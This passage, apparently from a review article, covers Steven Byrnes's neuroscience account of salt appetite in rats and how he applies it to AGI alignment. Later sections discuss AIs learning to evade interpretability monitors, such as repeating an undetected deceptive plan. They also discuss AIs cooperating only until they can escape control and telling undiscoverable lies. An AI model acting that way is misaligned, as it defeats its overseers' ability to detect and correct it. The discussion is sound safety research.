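Byrnes's 2024 essay tries to explain both results with one mechanism. He published it after Dickinson had severely criticised a draft with a somewhat different thesis.

In Byrnes's model, the Learning Subsystem contains many predictors called Thought Assessors. Each one takes the rat's current thought as input and sends a single quantity to the mostly innate Steering Subsystem. One Thought Assessor predicts valence, his term for the signal that determines whether the rat keeps a thought and acts on it or drops it. Hundreds of others make visceral predictions, which forecast specific bodily events such as tasting salt.

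A change in bodily state can affect behaviour through the valence prediction, because feelings such as thirst are inputs to the valence predictor. If a rat has drunk sugar-water while thirsty, the predictor has learned that the combination is good. When the rat later feels thirsty and thinks of pressing the lever for sugar-water, the predicted valence is high, the Steering Subsystem defers to the prediction, and the rat presses. Without that experience, the predictor has not learned that thirst is relevant.

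The other way requires no learning about the new state. The Thought Assessor for salt makes the same forecast as before, and the Steering Subsystem responds to it differently. Suppose that the forecast runs from 0 to 1, and that the innate circuit multiplies it by −3 when the body has enough sodium and by +3 when it is short:

| Lever | Forecast of salt | Innate response with enough sodium | Innate response when short of sodium |
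|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 0.9 | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| Sucrose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the rat's response to the salt lever changes, because the bodily state acts on a forecast of salt rather than on a general value. This fixes the main fault in the κ formula. The valence predictor has presumably still learned that the salt lever is bad, so the innate response also has to be strong enough to override it.

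Byrnes thinks both experiments ruled out the learned valence prediction as an explanation for success, since none of the untrained rats had relevant experience. Success then depended on whether a useful forecast reached the innate circuit, which happened in the salt experiment but not in the sugar-water experiment. In the sugar-water experiment, the Learning Subsystem had information that the lever led to a drink, and the Steering Subsystem had the rule that drinking is good for a thirsty animal, but no forecast of drinking connected the two while the rat was deciding what to press.

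### How far ahead visceral predictions reach

This explains little without a reason why the forecast arrives in one case and not in the other. Byrnes's main suggestion is timing. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt of salt water came as the lever withdrew. Byrnes treats this as no delay, because the rat's thoughts just before the squirt are much like its thoughts when the lever first appears. In Dickinson and Balleine's cage, a rat had to press the lever, walk to the drink and push open a flap. Byrnes proposes that visceral predictions fade quickly over such steps, while valence predictions extend much further back in time. He estimates that the valence predictor takes up perhaps 20% of the extended striatum in rodents, compared with a tiny fraction of a percent for each visceral predictor.

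The flap provides some of the best evidence for this. Balleine noticed in 1992 that rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever for food when they were full, but did not go on to open the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. Pressing the lever required incentive learning and opening the flap did not, even though both led to food. The smell of food behind the flap could have explained this, but a 1995 study examined the effect more systematically and found that incentive learning mattered only slightly for actions just before the outcome and more for earlier ones.

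A defender of the Pavlovian explanation can reasonably reply that going to the place where food appears is itself a response to a cue, which is how Dayan and Berridge classify putting the head into a food dish. They also note that a change in an outcome's value has less effect on cues, as on actions, the further they are from the outcome. The flap result therefore supports Byrnes's claim about distance but doesn't show that his mechanism is the cause.

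Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, and he felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. Byrnes thinks the idea of watermelon still had a good valence while Dickinson was far away, and only the sight of it triggered the forecast of nausea.

In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified this. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt his stomach churn at the thought of eating it, so some visceral predictions in humans do reach a long way. Byrnes suggested that the brain has several predictors of nausea and that the less sensitive ones can train the others, or that some of them at first respond only to signals, such as smells, that imagination does not produce. He still thinks valence predictions generally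 reach further. But if distance limits some visceral predictions much more than others, researchers need independent evidence about each one before they can use the theory to predict which tasks will require incentive learning.

### Two doors and a cage that smacked of salt

An experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) at first looks like a counterexample. It extended a 1968 study in which salt-deprived rats pressed a lever more without any chance to learn the new value of salt, although they had to walk to the drink. In outline, the cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing the lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, the doors were reversed. Overall, the two doors opened equally often.

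Dickinson and Nicholas then sealed the doors, disconnected the lever and gave the rats a salt appetite. Both groups pressed the lever equally often, so it made no difference whether pressing had ever produced salt water. Being short of salt made the rats press more, and they pressed more still if they had tasted more salt water in training.

Byrnes says the cage made the rats expect salt, since they had always been in it when they tasted salt water. In his account, the innate circuit responded with a general burst of motivation, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on. This seems right, although it would also fit Robinson and Berridge's view, with the cage as the cue. The result is much harder to reconcile with Gleave's planner. A rat that planned its way to salt with access to the true reward should have pressed more if pressing had opened the salt-water door.

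### Earlier experience that the experimenters missed

Another result shows how hard it is to be sure that an animal has had no relevant experience. In 1996, Shipley and Colwill repeated the sugar-water experiment with a weaker solution, and their thirsty rats preferred it immediately. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted theirs. They suggested that weak sugar-water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. On this view, the rats had done their incentive learning before the experiment began.

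Byrnes admits that something similar could explain the salt experiment. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and some of their food must have tasted slightly salty. Their valence predictors might have learned from this that salt is good in that state, then generalized to the lever. If so, the result could be explained without an innate response to a salt forecast. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he considers it worth testing.

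The sugar-water results lend his view some support. Rats did not learn the value of concentrated sugar-water from a lifetime of drinking water when thirsty. It would be surprising if they had learned from a few faintly salty mouthfuls to value a far stronger solution that they had only ever found disgusting.

### Dopamine and the circuits for salt appetite

Dopamine recordings fit the innate part of the explanation better than the part about cues. In 2016, researchers measured rapid dopamine signals in the nucleus accumbens while using sodium depletion to change the appeal of a strong salt solution. The response to the salt itself changed with the rats' need, regardless of their past experience. The response to a cue for salt developed only after the rats had extensive experience of salt as something good, and from then on it also varied with their need.

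The recordings fit poorly with Dayan and Berridge's suggestion that dopamine release might rise sharply when a rat first encountered the salt lever in the new state. They based this suggestion on the increase in Fos in the ventral tegmental area. Fos does not measure dopamine release, so the two sets of results don't strictly conflict. The rats' sudden approach to the lever also may not depend on a burst of dopamine in response to the cue. But the recordings don't support the idea that a forecast of salt can immediately drive the dopamine system in a new state.

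The evidence looks more favourable for food. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats eat their fill of either food or sucrose solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release quickly fell for the one they had just had, and returned to its earlier pattern when the rats were hungry again. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* summarises other studies, which found that hunger strengthens dopamine responses to food cues and thirst strengthens responses to water cues. But Dayan and Berridge point out that earlier learning is hard to rule out, because almost every rat has been full before, often while still eating. The review *Parallels and Overlap* notes that few researchers have recorded dopamine in real time while changing an animal's fluid balance.

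Aldosterone, a hormone that helps the brain detect a shortage of sodium, acts on the amygdala. Robinson and Berridge note that it also acts on neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a hindbrain region that handles taste. Salt appetite changes the response to the taste of sodium in the same region, according to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. So information about need and taste comes together in the part of the brain where Byrnes places the innate rules. These findings concern salt already on the tongue, but his theory also requires a learned forecast to reach the same circuits.

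### Rats without a neocortex

In the comments on *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Byrnes made a prediction that could test where that forecast comes from. He strongly expected rats without a neocortex to fail the salt experiment, and said he would be even more confident if they had also lost the hippocampus. He thought these parts of the brain learned what the lever meant.

Wolf, Dicara and Braun (1970), in *Sodium appetite in rats after neocortical ablation*, found that rats without a neocortex still drank more salt solution when they were short of sodium. But those rats could taste what they were drinking, so they did not have to remember anything. Remembering what a taste is worth seems to involve the cortex, however. In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning*, rats with damage to the taste region of the insula went through incentive learning while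 they were not hungry, but this learning had no effect on their behaviour in a later test without the food.

A 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill bears most directly on the prediction. Dayan and Berridge cite it as showing that rats can revalue what they have learned about salt without a neocortex. Byrnes had read parts of the study and disagreed, because he thought the rats did not have to seek salt from memory alone. He acknowledged that he might have misunderstood it.

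If rats without a neocortex approached the salt lever the first time they saw it while short of salt, Byrnes would have to accept that a lower part of the brain can learn what the lever predicts. His newer theory could allow for this more easily than the 2020 version, because it places Thought Assessors in the striatum and amygdala and lets some sensory signals reach them directly. He would not have to change the innate rule about salt, which he never placed in the neocortex.

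## What the rats were meant to show about AI, and what Byrnes built on it

Byrnes hoped that AI programmers could learn from the rats. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, he wrote that the genome was "trying" to install the goal of eating salt when the rat was short of it, and that it had succeeded. If genes can do this to a brain that learns most of what it knows after birth, a programmer might be able to do it to an AI that learns in a similar way.

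### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in the comments that this was "importantly technically false". Natural selection optimised rats only for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an animal spreads its genes through its own offspring and its relatives'. Rats have no concept of this fitness. Their complicated machinery, among other things, makes them value imagined states that they have never experienced but that resemble states their ancestors were in. On this view, the salt appetite is an example of inner misalignment, because a process with a simple criterion produced minds that don't represent that criterion.

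Yudkowsky also explained why people overlook this. Humans share much of the rat's machinery and can predict what it will do by imagining themselves in its place, so "keep your salt in balance" seems like a simple and natural goal to them. A programmer in natural selection's place would find the outcome bizarre. This implies that people who train an AI on a simple objective shouldn't expect it to learn an equally simple goal.

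Byrnes answered that they meant different things by "inner alignment", and that the brain fits both meanings. If AI training resembles evolution acting on whole brains, he agreed with Yudkowsky. His own comparison was between the genome and a programmer who has already written a powerful learning algorithm and now has to write the code that steers it. Byrnes had set out the two scenarios in July 2020:

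| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| What the programmers write | A training process and a score | The learning and planning algorithm, and code to steer it |
| Counterpart in nature | Evolution selecting whole brains | Innate circuits steering the neocortex |
| Training episodes | Probably millions | One long one, or several while debugging |
| Source of the AI's goals | Whatever the search happens to produce | Rewards and other signals during the AI's life |

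In both scenarios, the programmers don't know by default what the AI's goals are. The simplest steering code would send a reward whenever the AI did exactly what the programmer wanted. Byrnes expected this to work to some extent, but not reliably, because the AI would have to extrapolate from the rewards to new situations and might sabotage the steering code. He hoped to find something better in the brain's more elaborate steering circuits. He also conceded that "trying" was a metaphor and that he should have said the genome installed the goal in the neocortex subsystem, not in the rat's brain as a whole.

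The two accounts are compatible as descriptions of a rat. They disagree about AI only when combined with a forecast of how people will build it. In 2020, Byrnes thought steered optimizers were at least about as likely as the alternative. One reason was that a search is very slow if each candidate has to learn about the world from scratch. Evolution, for example, takes decades to test one human genome. He also thought people could write the learning algorithm themselves faster than a blind search could find it.

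This is still a bet. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes wrote that brain-like AGI would have somewhat more in common with the programs that learned to play Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. He guessed that LLMs would stop improving before they reached AGI as he defines it, but acknowledged that they hadn't yet.

Even if he is right about this, salt is an easy case because taste buds detect it. A later commenter, azsantosk, accepted Byrnes's analogy but pointed out that humans would probably have more descendants if they wanted genetic fitness directly, at least alongside their other goals. That they don't may mean abstract goals are hard to install in a brain-like system, and no sense organ detects genetic fitness. For a programmer, making an AI care about human welfare seems more like installing a desire for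 genetic fitness than installing a taste for salt.

Kevin Lacker found the rats unremarkable because teenagers are also attracted to people before they have any experience of sex. Byrnes replied that he thought the same learning mechanism was at work, with an extra step. The brain gets a clear signal when salt is on the tongue, but it has to compute an approximate one for "this person is attractive", probably starting from innate detectors for certain sights, sounds, smells and kinds of touch. So the genome can install goals that no sense organ detects directly, but the signal that trains them is less exact.

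### Rewarding an AI for what it thinks

In his July 2020 essay, Byrnes described a weakness of steering by reward. Someone who is afraid of addiction avoids the drug, so they never get the reward that would have made them want it. He suggested that an AGI would be easier to steer if the steering signals could respond to what it imagines, not only to what it does. He later added that the brain "sorta does this via supervised learning".

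*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* describes an AGI design based on the hypothesis that a separate learner detects thoughts of salt. The AGI would have many internal variables whose meaning nobody knows. An automated "interpretability" module would look for correlations between these variables and some properties of the AI's inputs that the programmers can label. The AI would get a reward when the module's output indicated that the AI was thinking about the right things, and a negative reward when it dropped the thought, so that the thought would tend to become a goal.

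If programmers labeled video frames in which someone gets hurt, the module would learn which internal variables tend to be active around those frames. If the same variables became active while the AI was considering a plan, the AI would receive a negative reward before it had hurt anyone. Byrnes wrote that he didn't know whether this design was a good idea, and that he couldn't recall seeing it before in the context of inner alignment.

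Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, commented that Byrnes's idea was basically a form of relaxed adversarial training, his favoured solution to inner alignment. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the programmers train the model on them. In the relaxed version, the adversary can describe a kind of situation without producing an input, and the programmers use tools to inspect the model's internals and judge how it would behave.

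One objection is that an AI might learn to fool the module. Byrnes had raised a version of this problem for the brain in his 2022 self-review, where a person learns to salivate by imagining a cracker. For AI, Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called using interpretability tools in training "The Most Forbidden Technique" because it would teach an AI to hide its thinking from those tools, which people need to catch it misbehaving.

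Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) and agrees with them about straightforward versions for LLMs. But he thinks a brain-like AI could avoid the most direct form of the problem, because it would keep its beliefs separate from its desires. In his simplified picture, the AI scores a plan roughly like this:

score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

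Each b measures how strongly the plan activates some concept in the AI's model of the world, and each w is how much the AI likes or dislikes that concept. Rewards change the w's, and wrong predictions change the concepts, a separation that an LLM doesn't have. The interpretability module reads the concepts, but the rewards it generates don't directly alter them, so training doesn't directly push the AI to rearrange its concepts until the module can no longer read them.

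A week later, Byrnes added a correction about an AI that already has two plans for deceiving people, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. If the AI happens to try the undetected plan, nothing bad follows, so it will tend to repeat it. It could also move toward that plan gradually if partly evading the alarm brings a somewhat better reward. Byrnes still considers this much less obviously doomed than the LLM version, since the rewards would not directly create the undetected plan. That is only a limited comfort, because the AIs he worries about are good at inventing plans, and one of them could come up with the undetected plan for some other reason.

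Byrnes also doesn't think the method works very robustly in people. His main example is his own account of many smart autistic adults. He thinks they find innate reactions to other people, such as the arousal caused by eye contact, so strong that they learn in early childhood to avoid those reactions by directing their attention elsewhere. They can still work out perfectly well that someone is angry, but the knowledge no longer triggers the innate reaction. In his model's terms, the belief is accurate but its connection to desire is weak. An AI that evaded its module could likewise understand human suffering very well.

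One commenter suggested using gradient routing, which confines a training update to chosen parts of a network, so that these rewards could change an LLM's desires without changing its beliefs. The commenter noted that nobody knows whether an LLM has separable parts of this kind, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

Byrnes keeps pursuing such a risky method because he thinks the usual alternative is worse. In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Under such a reward, punishing an AI for stealing amounts to punishing it for getting caught. He expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught, and eventually to cooperate only until it has a chance to escape control. Almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist by his definition, but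 he thinks human social and moral drives are not.

Byrnes explains the difference with a spider. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that one is behind you. If the innate reaction depended on the eyes alone, people would learn to stop it by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks a learned predictor sits between the world-model and the reward, and generalises from seeing a spider to believing that one is there. He proposed the same arrangement for the rats, with the taste of salt in place of the sight of the spider.

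### How much the essay shaped his agenda

Byrnes had most of the ideas before he wrote about the rats. He says the danger he works on has been the same since 2019, when he blogged about AGI safety as a hobby. He expects that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the learning algorithm of the human cortex, and that nobody will know how to give the resulting AGI good motives. He also went through a list of universal human behaviours in 2019 and tried to work out how the brain could produce them.

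*Inner alignment in the brain* (April 2020) described rewards travelling up to the neocortex and information flowing back down. In July, Byrnes compared steered optimizers with evolution. In October, *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* described the learner that became his favourite explanation of the salt signal. The November essay applied these ideas to the rat experiment. He also appears to have first proposed there that an AGI be rewarded according to an automated reading of its thoughts, although in July he had suggested that people or software might use interpretability tools to edit an AI's goals.

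LessWrong lists Byrnes's *Full-time AGI Safety!* (March 2021) among the posts that mention the essay. He later added a note to the essay directing readers to his *Big Picture of Phasic Dopamine* (June 2021) for an improved account of the brain regions involved. In 2022 he collected his views in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of 15 posts, and in August of that year the Astera Institute began funding his research. He published a revised version of the series in January 2026. According to *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, posts 2 to 7 present his picture of the brain and posts 8 to 15 apply it to AGI.

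In the series, Byrnes kept the central idea of the salt explanation, that an innate circuit uses a learned prediction to determine what to reward. But he made the single salt detector one of many Thought Assessors. He also came to describe these assessors as a simple form of interpretability, since they translate the brain's unlabelled concepts into quantities that innate circuits can use.

In 2022 Byrnes called the essay part of his route to "promising ideas in AGI alignment / safety". That seems fair, but it doesn't show that the rat experiment determined the direction of his research. He took the mechanism from his previous post, and his recent case for thought-based rewards relies on human compassion and pride. He has continued to use the experiment more narrowly, citing it in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* as evidence that the brain has an innate rule about salt.

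### From salt to compassion

An AGI has no use for a salt appetite, so Byrnes looked for innate drives worth copying. He spent years on the question and published *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch* in 2024. In November 2025 he wrote two posts on how the circuit he had proposed would explain everyday behaviour. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think the friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend is thinking about that person, and it makes people want others to like and admire them.

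Imagining someone's approval also brings a little of the reward. Byrnes thinks people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that we call the result pride. Pride matters for AI because a proud person can behave well when nobody is watching.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) considers what would happen if programmers gave an AGI these two drives. Byrnes thinks that Sympathy Reward alone could produce an AI that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips, since that would maximise pleasure. He hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this by making the AI take pride in honesty and in respecting what people want. He would leave out the corresponding drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights with them.

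Byrnes spends much of the post on ways this could fail. The AI might care too little about humans, or so much about teddy bears that it wastes resources on their welfare. Its plans for achieving outcomes might gradually crowd out its pride in behaving well. Its honesty might also depend on the risk of exposure. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligent AI could tell lies that nobody would uncover. He leaves this question open, noting that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash.

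If programmers keep correcting the learned detectors with new labels, new technology will eventually produce cases where the labels are wrong, and the AI will exploit the errors. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will change until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continuing the corrections. This is hardly a problem for a rat's salt detector, because the taste buds keep signalling salt correctly however much the rat learns.

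Since at least 2022 he has considered the alternative of setting an AGI's desires directly, for example by making it want to follow the law. In December 2025 he saw severe problems with both approaches and compared his year's work to wading through waist-deep mud. By July 2026 he was much more pessimistic about setting desires directly. He tentatively favoured what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would take pride in working out the truth and telling people even when they don't want to hear it. Its first job would be to help people decide what to do about the more powerful AIs about to arrive.

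Byrnes says this is very far from a finished plan, which would need a list of its assumptions and a way to test each one. He thought he would study the research on human personality next. If differences in the strength of innate drives explain why some people care more about truth than about pleasing others, programmers might learn which settings to give an AGI. Over the following seven weeks, Byrnes published mainly on LLMs and on AGI more generally.

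### Uptake by others

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes complained that "approximately nobody" working where neuroscience and AI overlap cares about the brain's reward function itself. He says that even his colleagues on Astera's brain-like AGI project are far from agreeing with him about the risk of human extinction.

An enthusiastic essay in the magazine Asterisk presents Byrnes's division of the brain into a learner and a steering system as a source of ideas for AI alignment. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain. The essay's examples are shame, laughter and birdsong. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song it learned from an older bird. These error signals are suppressed when it sings to a mate. So at least one animal seems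 to generate rewards by comparing its performance with something it has learned, and to change those rewards depending on the situation.

The author also cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes places most of the innate circuits. This would be expected if those regions contain many specialised rules, but it doesn't show that they read learned predictions as Byrnes proposes. The author calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence. The author adds that Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if sufficiently large LLMs turn out to be enough for AGI.
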